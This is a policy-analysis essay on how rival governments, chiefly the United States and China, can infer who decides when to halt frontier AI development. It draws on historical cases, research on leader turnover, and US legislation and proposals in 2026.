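Shared-fear deterrence works only if each side recognises that the other's fear is genuine. In the early 1980s, Soviet officials repeatedly warned of war, and American agencies disagreed for years about whether they meant it.

The Soviet KGB had been collecting signs of a surprise American nuclear attack since 1981. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany went on heightened alert. The NSA reported in December that the alert of another Soviet air force had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was responsible for US Air Force intelligence in Europe, had seen only part of this during the exercise and had advised against raising the American alert.

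In May and August 1984 the US intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They treated Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, describe how Britain, which had a source inside the KGB, tried to warn Washington. The State Department dismissed the concerns, and some Americans suspected the British of using the episode to make Reagan soften his rhetoric and delay new missiles. Even the CIA's director, William Casey, didn't fully share his agencies' confidence. In June 1984 he sent Reagan a memorandum describing "a rather stunning array of indicators", and Reagan called the events "really scary".

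The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the affair in 1990, reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets. It thought the agencies had made an "especially grave error" in assuming that because Americans knew the United States would not start a war, the Kremlin would believe it too.

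The board also criticised how the agencies reasoned. The May estimate explained each unusual Soviet action separately. This approach can go badly wrong even if every explanation is plausible. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that the fear is real and sees six odd events, each 1.5 times as likely if the fear is real as if it isn't. One event raises the chance only to 14%, which is easy to dismiss. All six raise it to 56%, if they are independent. Soviet military actions in 1983 weren't independent, so the true figure would have been lower, but treating every event as isolated discarded most of the evidence.

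The May estimate acknowledged uncertainty about how the Politburo made decisions but made confident claims about what Soviet leaders believed. In the terms of the five-actor example, it gave a firm threshold for a state while admitting that the state's rule was unknown.

The board had later information, above all from Oleg Gordievsky, the British source, who defected in 1985. But its verdict isn't final either. State Department historians, in a note in the National Security Archive, conclude that it "remains unclear" whether Soviet leaders believed an attack was coming. They also record that Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, doubted that Gordievsky's reports had much effect on Reagan's policy. Reagan had thought the Soviets were either paranoid or feigning fear to sway him.

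A government can be truly afraid and still publicise its fear to delay a rival's missiles. Likewise, a Chinese warning about losing control of AI could be sincere even if it also slowed American companies. American analysts would therefore learn little from asking whether the warning served China's interests, and more from checking whether Chinese regulators had made sacrifices at home because of the danger, such as stopping a valuable project.

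### Israel and Iran, 2010–12

American officials could follow Israel's debate over whether to bomb Iran's nuclear sites much more easily than they could follow debates in the Kremlin, but they still struggled to tell at what point Israel would act. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, favoured preparing a strike. The Israeli television programme *Uvda* reported in 2012 that in 2010 they had told the armed forces to get ready at short notice. The chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, and the head of the Mossad intelligence service, Meir Dagan, objected. Dagan reportedly warned that the ministers might be taking the country into war illegally, because the full government had to make that decision.

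In May 2011, after he retired, Dagan publicly called an air strike on Iran the stupidest thing he had ever heard. In April 2012 Yuval Diskin, the former head of the domestic security service, said he had no faith in Netanyahu and Barak's leadership. That month the serving chief of staff, Benny Gantz, told the newspaper *Haaretz* that he thought Iran's leaders were rational and would probably not decide to build a bomb.

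On Schultz's reasoning, so much expert dissent should have made an attack look unlikely. But in February 2012 David Ignatius of the *Washington Post* reported that the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, believed there was a strong likelihood of an Israeli strike that spring. Others suspected that Netanyahu was bluffing to get tougher sanctions on Iran. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that American agencies had monitored Israeli air bases and intercepted communications because the White House feared a surprise attack. At the United Nations that September, Netanyahu drew a red line on a cartoon of a bomb, which showed where he put the limit but not whether his ministers would support him.

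Israel did not strike in those years. In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak gave a different reason for each year. In 2010, Ashkenazi would not say that the armed forces were ready. In 2011, two senior ministers, Moshe Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz, withdrew their support. In 2012, the possible date clashed with a joint exercise with the United States. Barak had an interest in claiming that others had held him back, so his account calls for caution.

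If he was right, the person whose judgment blocked the strike changed from one year to the next, while Netanyahu's own threshold may not have changed. Dagan was the most vocal in 2011, after retiring from a post that had let him advise ministers but not vote with them. The two ministers who mattered were much less conspicuous. Panetta reportedly forecast a strong likelihood, not a certainty, so his forecast could have been reasonable even though it failed. But an analyst would have had better evidence from counting the votes in the small group of ministers handling the question than from counting the generals quoted in newspapers.

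### How Washington and Beijing read each other

China's agencies don't publish their assessments of the American disputes of 2026. According to ChinaTechNews, Chinese officials are wary of closed American models, but their concern is what Mythos and similar models can do, not who in Washington could stop them. Xi raised human control of AI with Trump in September, ten days after Trump had called the danger a hoax. The meeting is weak evidence that Beijing believes the president decides, because a visiting head of state would raise the subject with the president whatever he believed about the companies.

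A careful Chinese analyst could still use the American record to narrow down what governs American AI development. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that the shared fears of company heads govern it, that the president does, or that each developer continues until it chooses to stop. The company heads then asked for a general slowdown and didn't get one. If that outcome had a 10% chance under the first rule and a 90% chance under each of the others, the probability of the first falls from 33% to about 5%. The other two rise to about 47% each, because continued development was equally likely under both. After weeks of news about the quarrel, the analyst would still be unable to say whether Trump's threshold mattered.

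Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that private AI companies may have different interests from their governments, and that a state may need to deter the companies themselves. A Chinese threat that frightened the White House might then have little effect on developers, or might frighten one developer while its competitors carried on.

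American agencies have struggled to judge even China's technical progress, which should be easier to observe than a threshold. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) attributes the surprise to too narrow a focus on chips, computing power and datacentres, when DeepSeek owed much of its success to better algorithms. The same focus could cause a false alarm if American analysts saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and concluded that it was racing to superintelligence.

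According to AI Frontiers, Chinese spies have an easier task than American spies because American laboratories have weak security and Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate. But a spy who copies a test result from an American company learns how capable the model is, not whether the company, an agency or the president would stop it.

American analysts also have few Chinese disputes to infer a rule from. Z.AI's decision to hold back GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that the developer acted alone, because it would look much the same if a regulator had called the company first. The two countries don't mean the same thing by the terms they share, either. Lonergan notes that they have struggled to agree on what human control means for weapons that use AI, so an American who hears Xi say "human control" can't assume that he means what an American general would.

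### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to assume that the loudest voice speaks for the state. People who can stop a project have less need to campaign against it, while those who can't have to persuade others, often in public. Loud warnings can therefore be a sign that the speaker lacks power, as with Dagan in 2011. A president is both loud and powerful, but courts or ministers may still block what a president calls for. In the five-actor state, a rival that took the safety team's warnings as policy would expect a halt at 40. If the president decided, the rival would be wrong by 50 points.

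Another error is to mistake real dissent for deception. Officials who are used to a disciplined state may suspect that a public quarrel is staged, and sometimes they will be right. They can check by looking at what the participants lost. Anthropic lost its government business and spent much of 2026 in court, which suggests that its quarrel was real. An analyst who dismisses every disagreement as staged also ignores the best evidence for telling one decision rule from another.

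Analysts also assume that a rival's system works like their own, and this error is harder to notice because new evidence can seem to confirm it. A Chinese analyst who expects leaders to control companies might begin with an 80% chance that the American president decides, instead of 50%. When the project in the example continues past 70, that probability rises to 97%. The analyst may be right, but the confidence comes largely from the starting assumption. An American who expects Chinese companies, ministries and courts to check one another would make the opposite mistake about Xi. Either analyst can correct the mistake later if they give every plausible rule some probability at the start, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

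## Allowing for a change of leader or government

An analyst who has worked out who decides in a rival state must also allow for that person losing office. How much a change matters depends on the decision rule. Suppose the president decides alone and would stop development at 90. The president has an even chance of losing the next election to someone who would stop at 50. The average forecast is 70, but neither would stop there. If the safety team has a veto and would use it at 40, development stops at 40 whoever wins, unless the winner removes the veto. A new president can cancel an executive order on the first day but needs Congress to repeal a statute, so the analyst should find out whether the veto rests on an order or a statute.

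The date of the change matters as well as the odds. If the project is at 40 and gains two points a month, a successor who takes over in 15 months will find it at 70. A successor who would have stopped it at 50 can then stop it no earlier than 70, so the project stops at 70 if the president changes and at 90 if not. If the project reaches 90 before the handover, the outgoing president will already have stopped it.

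### New leaders and new supporters

*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) argues that foreign policy is more likely to change when a new leader represents different groups in society from the previous one. A prime minister who takes over from a party colleague still answers to much the same people, whereas one from the opposition doesn't. Leeds and Mattes also argue that the effect is weaker in democracies because of how they choose leaders and their rules for making policy.

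*Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) found that countries' votes at the UN General Assembly shifted more when a new leader relied on different social groups from the previous one, and that the effect was stronger outside democracies. According to a summary by Old Dominion University, DiLorenzo and Rooney found that leader turnover affects UN voting under a wide range of international conditions. But *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl, 2025) found no support, on any measure it used, for the idea that leader changes affect arms orders.

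A government can easily change its vote at the UN, but changing its arms orders involves budgets and contracts. AI development is more like arms orders. After a change of leader, a state's statements about AI will therefore probably change sooner than its effective threshold does.

*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023) discusses the United States, where Obama, Trump and Biden had very different supporters. American AI policy may be less steady than other American policy because it has rested largely on executive orders, which a president can sign or cancel without anyone's consent.

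### Why rivals test new leaders

*The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) models crises between states whose leaders may lose office. Each leader knows their own resolve, but rivals do not, and a successor may be more or less resolute. New leaders have a reason to bluff, because a reputation for firmness discourages later challenges. Rivals therefore have a reason to find out whether they are bluffing.

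Suppose a rival values a concession at 3 and a fight at −2. If it thinks the old leader is 90% likely to fight, the expected value of making a demand is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.5, so it doesn't make one. If it thinks a new leader is only 50% likely to fight, the expected value is 0.5, so it makes the demand. The new leader may then fight over something minor to impress future challengers. Amanda Licht, who has worked with Wolford, told Binghamton University that both leaders would rather avoid a conflict, but the chance of winning concessions from a weak newcomer tempts the rival to risk one.

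Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021), in *Same as the Old Boss?*, expect some changes of leader to be more dangerous than others, including those that bring in a democratic leader with no connection to the predecessor's coalition. Such leaders are also the most likely to change policy. With AI, the test of a new leader might be a cyberattack on a laboratory, or a training run past a limit that the previous leader had announced.

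Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, tested how much of a leader's reputation passes to a successor. In 2014, they asked 1,804 Americans to read about a territorial dispute and estimate whether one of the countries would back down. They randomly varied whether that country had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether it had done so under the same leader or a different one, and whether the leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy.

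Past firmness raised the expected chance of standing firm from 35% to 80%. It added about 35 percentage points even when a different leader had been in charge during the earlier disputes, so most of the reputation belonged to the country. Having the same leader added another 24 points if the leader had complete control and 16 if the leader had very little. In a second, more realistic scenario about Iran, having the same leader added 11 and 5 points, respectively.

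Renshon and colleagues conclude that reputations attach most strongly to whoever has influence over the decision. It makes sense to treat danger thresholds the same way, but their respondents only partly followed this logic. A leader with very little control over policy should hardly affect a forecast, yet in the first scenario the leader's identity still shifted forecasts by 16 points. A foreign government that reasons the same way will expect too much from a new president who can't overrule a safety team. Renshon and colleagues do expect leaders to reason more carefully than survey respondents. Their results, too, apply mainly to the threshold for sabotage.

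Danielle Lupton gives more weight to the individual leader, arguing in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) that new leaders acquire reputations separate from those of their predecessors and their states, based on what they say and do. RJISSF's *Roundtable 14 12*, a scholarly discussion of the book, calls it an important contribution to an unresolved debate. The two findings are compatible if a new leader starts with the country's reputation and gradually replaces it with their own. Until then, rivals may judge the leader by choices made at home, which Goldfien and colleagues found can also shape a reputation abroad.

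### What changed when Trump replaced Biden

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) calls it the most comprehensive of its kind. Under the Defense Production Act, the order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report the results of safety tests and any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which could reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

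Under Biden's order, a company whose training run passed 10^26 operations had to send a report but could carry on training. The order gave officials earlier information about large projects but no power to stop them, so it would be a mistake to record 10^26 as Biden's danger threshold.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. In March 2025, the Stimson Center predicted that he would restore some of it. The prediction proved partly right when he issued an order on voluntary vetting in June 2026.

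| | Under Biden's order | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting of large training runs | Compulsory above 10^26 operations | The order's requirement is gone |
| Government testing before release | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who decides whether to continue training | The developer | The developer |
| Government intervention in a release | None under the order | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

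The same people could stop a training run before and after the repeal, so a foreign analyst would have been wrong to see it as a large rise in America's effective threshold. The main loss was information, so officials may now learn of a dangerous project later and therefore act later.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The testing centre has changed more visibly. The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That June the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Trump administration also shifted its emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

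In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), quoting the Washington Post, reports that he started on a Monday and that the White House forced him out that Thursday because of his time at Anthropic. The department said only that it had decided to go in another direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

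His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Three months later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall had resigned. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and has stopped publishing its research.

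The centre had no power to stop a model under any of these names or directors. Burns might have been more worried than Fall about loss of control, but either of them could only have warned someone else. Burns's dismissal is also poor evidence of how dangerous the White House thinks AI is, since the reported objection was to his former employer. But the changes affect what reaches the president, because a centre with an acting head and an informal line to the White House is less likely to insist on an unwelcome finding. If it no longer publishes its reports, outsiders can't check whether it has softened its findings.

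### Other changes without an election

A company's threshold can change when its leadership does. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board's stated complaint was about honesty, so the affair is weak evidence of anyone's danger estimate. But an analyst who had recorded the board as OpenAI's final authority would have had to revise the record, because the employees had in effect overruled the board.

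Whether a new company head affects the state's threshold depends on the company. Suppose five developers would stop at 50, 55, 60, 65 and 72, and nobody can make them stop together. If the developer at 50 appoints a bolder head who would stop at 65, development still ends at 72. If the developer at 72 appoints a cautious head who would stop at 55, development ends at 65. A change at the most permissive company therefore matters more than the departure of a famous safety advocate, though the departure will probably get more news coverage.

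Leaders also change their minds, or seem to. On 14 September 2026 Trump was calling warnings about AI a hoax. On 29 September he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised safeguards, external audits and board oversight. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) notes that the accord left room for later legislation but created no regulator. It also cites a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated some of the language.

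The accord is weak evidence that Trump's estimate of the danger had risen. It came five weeks before an election, and it left the developers in charge, with what ABC News quotes him as calling "tremendous self-policing". Trump has since commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. If that report alarmed him and he then accepted a binding limit, an analyst could be much more confident that he had changed his mind.

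### The midterm elections of November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They took at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). In the Senate they took at least seven seats from Republicans, in states as different as Maine and Texas. An early count in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave them 53 of the 100 seats, including two independents.

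Democrats will set the agenda from January 2027, but they can't override a Trump veto without Republican votes. An override needs two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, they would need about 32 Republicans in the House and 14 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so about seven Republicans would have to agree before a bill reached the president.

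*Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* (Landers, 2026) reports that Trump has promised both to use his veto and to work with Democrats. If he would accept a weak limit on AI, Democrats can now draft the strictest version he would sign, but drafting the bill gains them nothing if he prefers no limit. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, treats the veto as a reason to pass light rules.

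AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Democrats' plans. Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards and the law to make clear that companies can be liable for harm their systems cause. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator, campaigned for an independent agency with power to police the developers. Other Democrats want to question company heads under oath.

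Liability could lower a company's risk tolerance without giving anyone a veto. If the prospect of lawsuits raised a director's ratio of loss to gain from 19 to 24, the tolerance would fall from 5% to 4%. This works for a cyberattack or an accident that the company survives, but it adds no deterrent against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that AI legislation is much more likely than people expect. He thinks a crisis could create enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that Democrats could put AI rules into the bills Congress has to pass each year. That would make a veto harder, because Trump would have to reject the rest of the bill too. Without a crisis or such a bill, the midterms will probably do more to change what Congress knows about AI than who can block legislation.

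### After Trump and after Xi

The next US presidential election is on 7 November 2028, and the winner takes office on 20 January 2029. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again. At the rate of two points a month used above, AI would advance by about 50 points between December 2026 and the inauguration. A cautious successor might therefore take office when AI is already far past the level at which he or she would have halted development.

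A new leader's supporters will be a better guide to AI policy than the fact that the leader is new. Vice President JD Vance would take over if Trump left office early, and would probably keep much the same coalition. As a senator, he warned that premature regulation could protect established AI companies from competition. A Democrat would bring in a different coalition and could replace Trump's executive orders on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's.

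China has no scheduled date for a change of leader. In 2018 it removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and Xi's more important post, general secretary of the party, never had one. He is 73 and has not named a successor. An analyst therefore has to estimate the chance of a change in any given year. A 5% chance each year, for example, would add up to about 23% over five years. A change would come with less warning than in the United States, and the UN voting research suggests that it could have larger effects if the new leader relied on different supporters.

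The decision rule could change too. When Mao Zedong died in September 1976, his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, took his posts, but by the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping was the dominant figure. American officials had faced a similar problem with the Soviet Union after Stalin. Renshon and colleagues quote a 1960 American record describing Nikita Khrushchev as "not quite comparable to Mr. Stalin", because he lacked the same arbitrary control.

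Suppose Xi decides alone and has a threshold of 40 for stopping development. If his successor had the same threshold but needed the agreement of two colleagues, whose thresholds were 60 and 70, the successor could not stop development before 70. China's effective threshold would rise by 30 points even though its new leader was as cautious as Xi.

### What a rival may do before the change

A state that expects its rival's next leader to be easier to deal with may delay hostile action. *When Leadership Uncertainty Encourages Peace* presents a model in which deterring an adversary is so expensive that war can look better than peace. If the adversary's leader is likely to leave office, the expense may be temporary, so keeping the peace becomes more attractive. A Chinese leader who thought the next American president might agree to an AI slowdown would have a similar reason to put off sabotage.

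Waiting is harder when the danger grows every month. If China would sabotage an American project once its danger reached 80, and the danger stood at 75 on election day, it would reach 80 at about the time of the inauguration, leaving the new president almost no time to make an offer.

A rival has reason to hurry if it expects the next leader to be less tolerant of its AI project. Suppose an American president would order sabotage of a Chinese project once it reached 90, the likely successor would do so at 50, and the project is at 45. China would gain by moving its datacentres to safer places and training as much as it could before the successor took office in January. American analysts might misread this rush, which came from fear of the next president, as a sign that China had become less afraid of AI.

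A third possibility is to make a deal with the outgoing leader. Iran agreed terms for releasing its 52 American hostages on 19 January 1981, President Carter's last full day in office, and freed them minutes after Reagan was sworn in. Reagan's administration kept to the agreement. But during the talks on the 2015 nuclear deal, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen", and Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018.

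The risk of withdrawal makes a deal less valuable to a rival. A deal worth 10 a year to Beijing is worth 40 over four years if it lasts. If a new president takes office after one year and has an even chance of abandoning it, its expected value is 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25. Beijing would therefore offer fewer concessions, or ask for terms that a successor would find hard to undo.

Whether an AI agreement survives a change of leader also depends on who signed it. Democrats already want more rules for AI, and Republicans would find it awkward to denounce an agreement that Trump had signed. A deal he made before leaving office might therefore outlast a stricter one made by a Democratic president in 2029. This gives Beijing a reason to negotiate with him, even though he has called the danger a hoax.

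## Fixing a threshold that rivals can read

An agreement with Trump would be worth more to Beijing if Chinese analysts could tell what would make the United States stop. In the five-actor state, the safety team would stop development at 40 and the president at 90. A rival that knows every actor's threshold but not the decision rule can tell only that the state would stop somewhere between those two points. A government can narrow that range by publicly settling whose estimate counts or by bringing the actors' thresholds closer together, or it can deliberately leave the range wide.

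| Option | Who would decide | What a rival could observe | How it could be undone | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A halt written into law | Legislators set the trigger, officials and courts apply it | The text and any court cases | Repeal, waiver or non-enforcement | Work continues past the trigger without penalty |
| An agency that can block training | The agency's head | Its orders and reasons | Dismissal of the head, budget cuts | No orders at all, or orders only against disfavoured companies |
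| An independent assessor | Whoever acts on its findings | Published test results | Loss of funds or of access to models | A major model appears without a report |
| A shared scientific report | Each actor, as before | The report itself | Governments withdraw support | Officials stop citing it |
| A trigger agreed with the rival | Both governments | Inspections and messages | Withdrawal | A refused inspection or an unanswered message |
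| Deliberate ambiguity | The leader | Past behaviour only | A careless public promise | The rival goes further than the leader will tolerate |

### Triggers in statute

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is the model for most American legislation on frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes its logic: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. A developer must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law also protects employees who report certain risks. A critical incident triggers only a report, and California gave no official the power to halt a training run.

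New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal. California's governor had vetoed a similar ban in 2024. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have all settled on requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law.

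These laws leave a rival's range at 40 to 90 because they don't require anyone to stop at any level. A law requiring a halt at 60 would narrow it to between 40 and 60. Anyone with a veto could still stop development sooner, but nobody could lawfully continue past 60.

That assumes the president enforces the law, and Chinese analysts have a recent reason to doubt it. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the app or have it banned in the United States, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. On the day he took office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he repeatedly extended that order. If a president can ignore a halt in the same way, the range goes back to 50 points.

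Presidents can also satisfy a law by adjusting the estimate it depends on. From 1985 the Pressler Amendment cut off most American aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Reagan and George H. W. Bush signed the certificate every year until 1989, while Pakistan was helping the United States against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Bush refused in 1990, after those forces had left. Pakistan's programme had advanced by then, but Washington had also become more willing to offend Pakistan. A rival reading an AI law should therefore check which official has to certify that the trigger has been reached.

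Congress has considered several AI bills but passed none. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing of advanced models by the Energy Department, while other members tried to stop the states from regulating AI at all. On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four cosponsors from both parties, introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary, traces the bill to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

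*The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill, defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The definition sets no level of capability, so whoever applied it would in effect choose the threshold. The bill would license private verification organisations to check developers. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* compares that approach with giving the decision to the Commerce Department's testing centre, and finds the government route simpler because the roles are already familiar.

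The choice affects what a rival can predict. If developers could pick their verifier, they would have reason to pick the most permissive. With five verifiers whose thresholds varied around 60 as those of the five developers discussed earlier did, the effective threshold would then be about 72. A government centre might also be wrong, but developers could not switch to a more permissive verifier.

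Federal law could also override the states. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which would copy the state laws into a federal one and bar the states from adding to it. Dario Amodei wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. His is probably safer, since a careless Congress could not lower the standard everywhere at once. But a foreign government would find a single national rule easier to read than one rule plus whatever California and New York add to it.

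### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, is the most detailed proposal yet from a company head for giving the government a veto. It outlines a law under which developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

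The government could block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), wants a defined administrative process for this to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The export-control directive against Fable 5 is the obvious example of what he wants to avoid. LawAI describes that directive as a de facto licensing regime and argues that Congress should replace such improvised measures with a statute.

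The plan also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

In the five-actor state, the new agency would become a sixth actor with a veto. If foreign analysts expected it to act somewhere between 50 and 70, their range for the state would shrink from 40–90 to 40–70. The range would not shrink further at first, because "unacceptable risk" has no number attached and analysts would have to infer one from the agency's early decisions. They would learn more from each order the agency published with its reasons. But if the president could dismiss the agency's head for blocking a favoured project, the top of the range would go back to 90.

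Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts that any procedure can remove the contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He supports the blocking power anyway, since he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks. Inspectors can measure computing power but can only estimate capability, and he would rather limit the computing power that developers spend on AI research than wait for a model to reach a dangerous capability.

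The waiting period is easier to check than a risk judgement because it runs between dates, although an outsider would need the embedded evaluators to know whether a company was secretly using its new model. The wait affects when a state reaches a given level but does not determine where it will stop. Lifland's modelling suggests that a 60–90 day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions. At two points a month, the two-month delay would give a rival about four points' worth of extra time to notice a problem and raise it.

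Anthropic has started on its own by committing to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and not because of any security incident. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at two or three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. The two assessments are compatible because the delay sets the company back commercially while its research continues.

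Foreign analysts could misread a published threshold as the point at which a company will stop. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had said weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Anthropic moved staff to safety work and delayed a training run, but it did not stop.

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that a company was shaping rules to suit itself. In September he had said that companies wanting to slow down don't need Washington's permission (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). In October he had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated any model trained with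 more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model, and Sacks expected it to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

He has a fair point about the number, which is a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order even though training runs have grown since then. But legislators can fix that fault in the draft by exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties. His argument about permission is weaker. Anthropic did slow down without permission, and by Lifland's figures that gave the world a few extra days. A company that stops alone mostly gives its place to a competitor, which is why the company heads asked for a rule that would bind everyone.

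The charge of capture itself is harder to dismiss. Anthropic can afford audits that a start-up can't, and it has just sold shares to the public. But the plan would let officials block Anthropic's own models. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules, which few companies trying to capture a regulator would ask for. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports his position on liability in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

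The companies could still capture the agency later, which would matter to a rival. If the agency depended on them for tests and staff, it might come to share their estimates. Its veto would then add little, because it would object only when the company already had.

The plan's prospects are poor for now. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic, and Trump could veto any bill. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains instead that nobody has worked out what pacing AI would mean in practice. He expects governments to try it anyway once the speed of progress frightens them, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommended contingency plans that would let officials act quickly in such a case. A secret plan of that kind might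 settle whose estimate counts inside the government, but a rival couldn't read it.

### An independent assessor

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best working example of an assessor outside the companies. It belongs to a government department, so it is independent of developers but not of ministers. It has no legal power to demand a model or to stop one, but it can publish its findings, as it did when it confirmed how well Astra could attack a network.

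Such reports reduce uncertainty about how far a project has advanced, but not about who decides where the state will stop it. A rival has to know both how far the project has advanced and where it will stop. If foreign analysts know that a state will stop at 60 but may misjudge its current level by 15 points either way, they can't tell whether it is near the limit or past it. A good public test might cut that error to 5 points. It wouldn't narrow the threshold range of 40 to 90, because a president who would stop at 90 could read the report and carry on.

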